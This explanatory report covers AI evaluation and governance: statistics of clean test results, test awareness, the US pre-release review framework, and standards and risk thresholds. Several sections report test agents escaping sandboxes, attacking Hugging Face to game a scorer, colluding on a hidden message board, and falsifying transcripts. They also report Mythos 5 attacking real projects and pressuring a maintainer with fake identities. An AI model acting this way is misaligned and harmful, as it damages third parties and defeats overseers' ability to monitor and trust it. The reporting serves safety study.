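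Agents make testing harder. A joint exercise in July 2025 tested them for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and one different choice near the start can change everything that follows, so one run is a poor predictor of the next. Results also depend on how much computing the agents are allowed to use. If one institute stops its agents earlier than another does, the two may report different results that are both accurate.

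The network finished its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). At a meeting in Seoul that month, its members were still raising open questions about how to evaluate agents. Until they answer these questions, a government that relies on another country's test needs to know the test's settings and number of runs as well as the score.

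### What a clean result means

A model that refuses all 300 of an evaluator's requests for help with a forbidden task might still comply occasionally. A short calculation shows how often that could happen.

Call the chance of failure in each trial *p*, and assume that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect another. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is high, such a clean result would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually set the limit at luck of one in twenty, so we look for the value of *p* that gives

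(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If people make the same kind of request a million times a day, the evaluator can't rule out 10,000 failures a day, though the true number might be far lower, or even zero.

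| Clean trials | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Possible failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

Evaluators can automate short questions and ask thousands of them, but they can't run three million simulated attacks that would each take a human 20 hours.

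Models may fail more often in real use than the table suggests. Test questions are rarely independent, so 300 rewordings of 30 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would raise the limit from 1% to about 10%. Attackers also look for the wording most likely to work instead of choosing requests at random, and they try again when it fails. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and could then share the method.

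A forecast based on a test can also be too high, because most people who use a model are asking for help with an email or some code. If only one use in a thousand resembles the request in the test, the 10,000 possible failures become 10. To turn a test result into a forecast, an evaluator therefore needs to know how people use the model, and the developer holds that information.

### Why a test can miss a danger

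The calculation accounts for chance, but more trials cannot correct for a badly designed test. If the evaluator uses poor prompts or too little computing power, the model may fail all 300 times at something a more patient attacker could get it to do. Cheating can also make scores too high. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber evaluations. An agent that finds the answer without carrying out the attack gets a point for a skill it has not shown, although it may have shown a different one that the evaluator did not intend to measure.

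Some models also recognise tests. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behaviour tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. It did so most often in tests of behaviour such as resisting shutdown, where evaluators most need to see how the model behaves naturally.

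Anthropic has since looked inside its models for signs that recognising a test influenced their behaviour. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the model behaves better or worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, or by how much. Anthropic could get the 43% figure only because it can examine the inside of its models. An evaluator with an ordinary interface would have to rely on what the model wrote.

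Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic, but this is difficult with capable agents. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems, and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of its research.

A test result can also go out of date, as Brundage and colleagues warned about audits. A customer may connect the model to a tool that the evaluator never tried, and users of an open-weight model can change the model itself. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training by someone else might undo it. An evaluator who tested only the original model would miss any dangerous ability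 added by that training.

Testing before release can also come too late, because a model can do harm while it is still inside the company, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents it was testing had used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and had then broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. It had turned off the usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had put the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access.

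Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. Agents gained administrator-level control over part of its production systems, reached credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other companies' services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The technical report also describes several missed warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in a shared software store, and an internal team saw some of this activity along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July other responders shut down the store after discovering that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI restarted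 its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day.

Hugging Face had better monitoring of the agents that attacked it than OpenAI, which was testing them. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it, stopped it and announced it on the 16th. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on the 19th.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had started looking for ways to cheat after OpenAI unintentionally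 gave them impossible tasks. They attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. These falsifications were small experiments that were easy to spot, and Greenblatt wrote in a separate summary that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But evaluators rely on transcripts to find out what happened in a test, and these agents were learning how to alter them.

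The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how much damage the agents did or how well the company responded. Public information on those questions comes mostly from OpenAI's own account, in which the company concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators in a fuller inquiry to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The training data could matter a great deal because the prototype had trained during the weeks when agents were already using a message board.

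Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that cyber tests and expert assessments had already suggested that models were capable of such an attack. The ability tests had worked in that respect, but they had given much less warning that hundreds of agents would attack an uninvolved company to get a better score.

### The incident at UK AISI

Two weeks later, UK AISI, one of the government bodies that check AI companies, also had an incident. It was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. Unlike OpenAI, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape to get online.

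UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in 10 of the runs went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and the outcome had depended on human vigilance.

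The actions began on 25 July. UK AISI's security team noticed them on 28 July through general network monitoring and stopped the tests within an hour. The institute had no dedicated real-time monitoring for the evaluation. It also admitted that mistakes in some prompts had led agents to treat the tasks as having no permitted solution, although agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

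Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports that Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs with misbehavior. It was used in 43 runs, so it misbehaved in about 21% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35 runs. The other five models did not misbehave, but they shared only 44 runs, or about nine each if the institute divided them evenly. A model with nine clean runs could still have a failure rate of up to about 28%, so any of the five might be as prone to this as Mythos 5. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

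UK AISI then recreated the situation in simulations to find out why Mythos 5 had acted this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

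Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss on the grounds that the model thought it was only a test, because Mythos 5 thought the same when real people were involved. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Safety rules for testing

Both organisations had sensibly turned off safeguards to measure what the models could do, but this left the most dangerous versions running with fewer protections than the products customers use. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

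Similar failures had already gone unnoticed elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests. A testing partner had mistakenly connected the models to the internet while telling them they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but did not find the fourth, which happened in January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

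UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had tightened control over internet access, added live monitoring of each test and changed how it designs evaluations. It had earlier promised to check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. OpenAI introduced stricter controls on its research systems and accepted that they would slow its work.

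These rules make tests less realistic. A human attacker can use the internet, and an agent tested without it may look less capable than it is. UK AISI hopes to keep most of the realism by controlling which parts of the internet an agent can reach. It can answer some questions without using the real internet. In September it used simulations to test whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would carry out the kind of unauthorised attack on a software project that Mythos 5 had attempted in July. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

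## The US government's review of models before release

Like Britain, the US tests frontier models only when their developers agree. Testing started in 2024 with agreements between a few developers and a small office in the Commerce Department. In June 2026 President Trump added a second system, in which national security agencies do most of the work under rules that are not public.

### CAISI's testing agreements

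CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic let it test major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. None of these agreements, from 2024 or 2026, lets CAISI block a release.

In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which let outsiders see some of what the agreements produced. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its findings, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

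The same story describes a struggling office. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April its new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials said staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could tone down findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Published test reports would help outsiders judge who is right.

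### What the executive order sets up

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. The order doesn't mention CAISI, so the government's most experienced testers of frontier models have no guaranteed part in the review.

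The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" about covered frontier models under the order, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. That phrase could refer to setting the threshold, judging a particular model, or both.

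Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The word "other" suggests that the government is the first trusted partner. It also means that the 30 days end when the next partners receive the model. The order sets no timetable for public release, although press accounts often say that the 30 days end then.

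Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Two provisions near the end of the order have received less attention. One preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The other says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under the order.

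### Why 90 days became 30

Trump nearly signed an earlier version of the executive order in May that would have allowed a 90-day review. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (with Nguyen) that Trump pulled it over concerns that such a long review would make American developers less competitive with China. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. BGR also notes that the signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult.

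Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A 90-day review equals a quarter to a half of that lead, and a 30-day review equals a twelfth to a sixth. A review sets a developer back by less than these fractions suggest, because the developer can keep working on its next model while officials examine the current one. It still loses sales during the review, and customers wait longer for the model.

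The shorter review leaves testers less time to find out what a model can do. Vinh Nguyen, writing with Ferren, warns that a model may look unremarkable in isolated tests but become a powerful hacking tool when connected to an automated system with access to real networks. Testers have to build and try such combinations, and they have few people who can do this.

Defenders also lose time. Ferren sees the order as an attempt to give them time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities. Finding flaws is often easier than installing the fixes, which school districts and water treatment plants struggle to do. The federal government has also cut its own cybersecurity workforce. A month is unlikely to be enough for defenders, and three months might not be either.

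### A hypothetical model, date by date

Suppose an American company is developing a closed model called Heron and wants to follow the order's process. The steps and the 30-day limit in this example come from the order. The dates are made up, because the order contains none.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The developer asks whether Heron is a covered frontier model | Which office answers, what it needs to see and how soon it must reply |
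| 11 January | Officials run the classified benchmark | Whether they test Heron with its safeguards off, and with which tools |
| 18 January | The NSA's director designates Heron as covered | Whether the developer gets reasons or can appeal |
| 25 January | The government gets access for 30 days | What reviewers look for, and whether retraining Heron restarts the clock |
| 8 February | The developer and officials choose a regional bank and a power company as trusted partners | Who qualifies, and who decides if the two sides disagree |
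| 24 February | The 30 days end and the partners get Heron | What happens if reviewers have found a serious problem |
| 24 March | The public gets Heron | How long the partners' head start should last, and whether officials have a say in the date |

Heron reaches the public 79 days after the developer's first request, although the only waiting period in the order is 30 days. A slow answer in January could make the process even longer. The developer could also skip the process, since the order imposes no penalty for not participating.

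The most serious gap is on 24 February. If the reviewers discover that Heron can break into the control systems of power stations, section 3 gives them no power to stop the release and no procedure for requesting a delay. Officials would have to persuade the developer or look for a power in some other law. The administration had already done both by the time the agencies finished the framework.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

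On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such controls are meant to keep technology from foreign buyers, but these took both models off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before making them available again, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The agencies had not yet finished the framework, so there was no agreed test of whether the security changes were good enough.

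Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners. The company said that it had limited the release at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which quotes both statements, also cites an 8 July report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview. Later in July, Google said that it too had given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

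The GPT-5.6 episode resembles the process set out in the order, with government access first, then trusted partners, then the public. It also exposed a limit of any review tied to release. The attack on Hugging Face began two days after the launch. Officials reviewing the public product would have learned little about how safely OpenAI was using GPT-5.6 Sol internally without its usual safeguards. The prototype involved would never have started the 30-day clock, because OpenAI never meant to release it. A developer may ask officials about any model "under development", but it has little reason to ask about one it doesn't plan to release.

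### The secret framework

According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the deadline, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the text with companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026), so even the companies that have seen the rules are working largely from memory.

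People at or close to the meeting described parts of the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to their final form. This makes the results more relevant to the released product but leaves less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

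These details add a little to Heron's timetable but don't specify who can be a trusted partner, or whether an allied government could be one. The September report adds that the final text includes no process for telling the public about real-world incidents that models cause before release, even though officials completed the text ten days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

The framework also excludes open models, although the order does not. The administration may have excluded them because many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review. But a check before release is most valuable for open models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. An American developer with a very capable open model would apparently be left out of the review too.

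In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The non-profit Protect Democracy had already requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It went to court to get it, and in mid-September narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework, documents identifying the trusted partners and the legal authority for the programme.

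On 30 October the government reported that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that officials had to provide, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides had reached an agreement in September.

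The government gave three legal grounds for withholding the seven pages. The first protects classified information. This is odd because in August the White House official had defended keeping the framework private by saying that officials need not "broadcast" unclassified material. Officials may have classified part of it since, or the remark may have been imprecise. The second covers information that other laws keep secret. The third mainly protects discussions within the government, which hardly seems to apply to a final text that officials had already shown to a group of companies.

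In November and December the administration's public efforts focused on a different arrangement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," which covers companies' internal controls and outside audits. Six developers had signed it after meeting Trump in September, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for the commitment's four main goals, though Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Outsiders will be able to see whether the companies meet these public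 deadlines, but they cannot check the review of models before release in the same way.

### Has a voluntary review become a licence?

Adam Conner argues in his Center for American Progress article that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. He says the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. As soon as the order appeared, the law firm Ropes & Gray described it in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) as voluntary in form but with "significant institutional architecture" behind it.

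The administration's answer is in the order, which disclaims any licensing requirement. Officials can also point out that section 3 neither requires anyone to submit a model nor penalises refusal. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to advance innovation and strengthen the country's cyber defences.

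That answer is correct about section 3 but doesn't settle the dispute, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises. The export controls rested on separate powers, which the order expressly leaves unchanged. An administration can therefore truthfully say that the order created no licence and still use another law to keep a model off the market.

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission to act and faces a penalty for acting without it. The launch of GPT-5.6 fits the first part well. OpenAI wanted to release the model to everyone, but officials asked it not to, and it waited until they agreed. The evidence that OpenAI faced a penalty is weaker. Conner says OpenAI certainly took note of what had just happened to Anthropic, which seems likely, but nobody outside the government knows what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused.

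Conner goes too far in suggesting that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests. The controls on Fable 5 followed Amazon's threat report about a model already on sale, and public accounts do not link them to a refusal to take part in a review. The episode looks more like a product recall. A government may well need the power to order one, and Conner accepts that another administration might have acted the same way. Conner's distrust comes partly from the Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic.

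"Licensing in practice" fairly describes how OpenAI launched one model in the summer of 2026. It is harder to say whether the phrase describes the system since August, because outsiders don't know which companies have submitted models or what officials told them.

An informal licence can be worse for a developer than a formal one, because a company that is refused a formal licence can usually ask for reasons and appeal, but a request from the White House leaves it nothing to appeal against. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. This would put into law, and limit, a power that the administration already seems to have.

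The courts might rule on these reviews before Congress legislates on them. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, writes in a post that thezvi quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that the most important legal questions in AI are about the First Amendment. Ball asks whether creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and who outside the companies could bring a case. American courts are very suspicious of rules that make people get official permission before publishing. If they treated a model's release as speech, an informal licence would be hard to defend, although Ball expects the national security issues to make any such case difficult.

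China's system is openly compulsory. Its published 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Chinese regulators have concentrated on political and other forbidden content, while the American benchmark measures hacking ability. American developers can decline their government's review, but may not be able to find out what it involves.

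### What secrecy protects and what it costs

There are strong reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If the NSA published its test tasks, developers could train their models on them, and scores would then mean much less. Foreign intelligence services could also learn from a published threshold which attacks American officials fear most. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, which is critical of the framework, agrees that some technical details of the benchmark should stay classified.

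The same reasoning applies to parts of the framework. Details of where the government stores unreleased models and who can access them would help a thief. Companies may also share more if they know their trade secrets will stay private. But it's hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the deadline for an NSA decision, or whether a developer can appeal. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework secret "baffling" and objected to governing such important technology through rules that are both secret and voluntary.

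Secrecy also gives large firms an advantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that open-source developers mostly missed the preview. The three leading developers also commented on the draft. A company that missed the preview can't plan a launch around a review it hasn't seen, and investors can't estimate how long the review might take. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), people in the industry worry that firms without a briefing won't opt in because they know too little about the framework. The review would then miss the developers the government knows least about.

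This argument has limits, because some smaller companies did attend the August meeting and the White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" firms than the leading three. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework and avoid the wait. The disadvantage falls mainly on a company that is about to catch up with the leaders and learns late in development that the review applies to it.

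Secret rules can also hide favouritism. Conner imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a trusted partner before an election. No evidence suggests that anything like this has happened, but the order does not rule it out, and the public would have no way of finding out. Protect Democracy makes a similar complaint in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the administration has a record of playing companies off against one another and retaliating against those that resist. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the text.

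Honest mistakes may be the more likely problem. If the NSA set its threshold too high, a dangerous model could reach the public without a review, and outsiders might learn of the error only after an attack. If it set the threshold too low, reviewers would spend their time on harmless models. Scientists usually catch such mistakes by checking one another's methods, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did in their joint tests, but only the few people with access to the NSA's benchmark can check it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that allied governments outside the process have to guess how it works.

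Tech Policy Press suggests a compromise in which officials keep the detailed tests classified but publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, and update it as models improve. A developer could then tell whether to expect a review. Any such screen would be crude, since a small model with good tools might fall below a limit on computing power and a large but harmless one might exceed it. These errors matter less if the screen only determines who should contact the government and the classified benchmark still determines which models are covered.

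### Separating the standard-setter from the assessor

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check the NSA's work without making it public. Its author, Mingyan Liu, reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. When one official does both, nobody outside the agency has the access and expertise to notice an error.

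Liu would bring in federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities, staff who understand AI and cybersecurity, and working relationships with the agencies involved. A centre would assess the model and federal officials would still make the final decision, much as in the government's FedRAMP programme for cloud services.

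These centres would be more independent of AI companies than most evaluators are, because their contracts restrict outside work and they do not depend on fees from the developers whose models they would assess. They would be much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and funds much of their work. Liu counts these existing relationships as an advantage. They do help with speed, but they also make it harder for a centre to give the government bad news, such as that its benchmark was badly designed.

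Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would also need time. In Heron's case, the laboratory would have to work alongside the NSA during the 30 days or delay the decision in January. The proposal would be stronger if the government also published a yearly count of how often the laboratory and the NSA had disagreed. The count would reveal no test questions, and Congress would have a reason to ask for a classified briefing if it was high or always zero.

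Liu's other, simpler recommendation is that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. An electricity company that could use a model to find and repair flaws in its network might qualify, but a political party would not. Published criteria would let a small utility apply without contacts in Washington and let a rejected applicant see what it lacked. Officials could still favour some qualifying organisations over others, so they would also need to explain their choices, at least to Congress. The recommendation requires no new laboratory or access to the benchmark, and NIST could start on it while the court case over the framework continues.

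## Standards and the laws that rely on them

The NSA can keep its benchmark secret because nobody else has to apply it. When rival companies, auditors and courts all have to apply a requirement, they need a written standard they can read and argue over. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, but a company could not use any of the best-known ones to determine whether its next frontier model is too dangerous to release.

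### How a standard is made

An international standard starts as a proposal, usually from a national standards body. At ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, proposals on AI go to a joint committee called SC 42. If enough countries agree to take part, a working group of experts, many of them from companies, writes a draft. The committee comments and the group revises until no important party has a sustained objection, which is what standards bodies mean by consensus. National bodies then vote. At ISO, a text passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. After publication, companies can check their own compliance with the standard or pay an outsider to check it.

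An ISO/IEC standard usually takes 24 to 36 months to develop, and one from the engineers' association IEEE takes 18 to 48 months, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). More delays usually follow publication. ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, but their requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it came 19 months later. ISO 27001, the information security standard, took about a decade to become widely adopted, according to *Position* (2026), which attributes such delays to slow procurement and formal approval. Much of this time is spent on consultation, which is also why rivals and foreign governments accept the resulting standards.

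*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the steps that the EU adds. The European Commission asks two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support a particular law. The drafters use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An annex matches each requirement to a provision of the law, and independent consultants check the match. After the national bodies have voted, the Commission cites the text in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume the company has met the matching legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise.

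### Standards for organisations and standards for products

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard that requires an organisation to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers can meet the standard while accepting very different levels of risk.

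A product standard sets a test and a pass mark for the product itself, as in the coffee pot example. Few such standards exist for frontier models. ISO and the IEC could model 42001 on older management standards for quality and information security because an internal audit works much the same way whatever the company makes. A product test is harder to write because two laboratories must get the same result when they run it on the same product.

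Bisconti and Galisai explain why AI makes this difficult. A model can give different outputs to the same input. Small changes in the test data can cause large drops in performance, and nobody can explain how most models work internally in enough detail to prove they are safe. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a standard could accept some variation, as long as the property the laboratories are measuring stays within stated limits.

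Someone still has to choose the threshold for passing. Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards supply the methods and each industry set its own thresholds, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. This should work for a tool that reads X-rays, but a frontier model has no single purpose, and no industry body covers misuse such as breaking into a hospital's computers.

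### A worked requirement

If a regulator tried to enforce the rule "The model must not give a novice serious help with a cyberattack", two evaluators could disagree about what "novice", "serious" and "help" mean. Companies' own rules have similar problems. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that Amazon's safety framework refers to "material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker, where uplift is the extra ability someone gains from using a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that this wording leaves "material" undefined.

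The regulator could define a novice as an adult with no training or work experience in computer security. It could define serious help as help that lets a novice take full control of a machine on a specified test network within ten hours. To measure this, evaluators would compare novices who can use the model with similar novices who have only a search engine and ordinary software.

The next job is to choose a threshold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose basing it on expected harm:

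harm per year = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

The harm the model adds is the total harm with the model minus the total without it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that novices make 20,000 serious attempts a year, 10% succeed without AI, and each success causes $500,000 in damage. The damage without the model would be $1 billion a year. If the model raised the success rate to 20%, the damage would be $2 billion, so the model would have added $1 billion.

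California and New York both use $1 billion in damage to help define a catastrophic risk. California's figure applies to a single incident, so using it as a yearly limit is a policy choice. If the regulator does so, the threshold is an increase of 10 percentage points.

For the test, evaluators would randomly assign volunteers to the two groups. *Beyond Automation* (2026) used a similar design to study penetration testing, in which people break into a network with its owner's permission. It placed 40 people in matched pairs and gave one member of each pair an AI coding agent. The same agent working alone could not gain access to any internal machine, so testing the model by itself may underestimate what a person could do with it.

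Forty people would be too few for this requirement. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates in the two groups and each group has *n* people, we can be about 95% confident that the true increase is no higher than

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) + 1.645 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

Suppose 10% succeed in both groups, so the model appears to give no help. With 20 people in each group, the upper limit is still about 16 points, which is over the threshold. With 200 in each group, it is about 4.9 points.

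The regulator also needs a safety margin, because criminals will have longer than ten hours and will share whatever works. It could require the upper limit to be below 5 points, half the threshold. In the trial with 200 people in each group, the model would only just pass. One more success in the group with the model would raise the upper limit to about 5.5 points and the model would fail, so a sensible developer would pay for a larger trial.

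The table sets out the whole requirement and what researchers would still need to find out.

| Part | Example | What science cannot yet supply |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Novices with no security background try to take full control of a machine | Evidence that volunteers behave like criminals |
| Threshold | An increase of less than 10 percentage points | Reliable figures for attempts and damage |
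| Test | A randomised trial with at least 200 people per group | A proven link between success on a test network and success on real ones |
| Safety margin | An upper 95% limit below 5 points | How far attackers will improve on the volunteers' methods |
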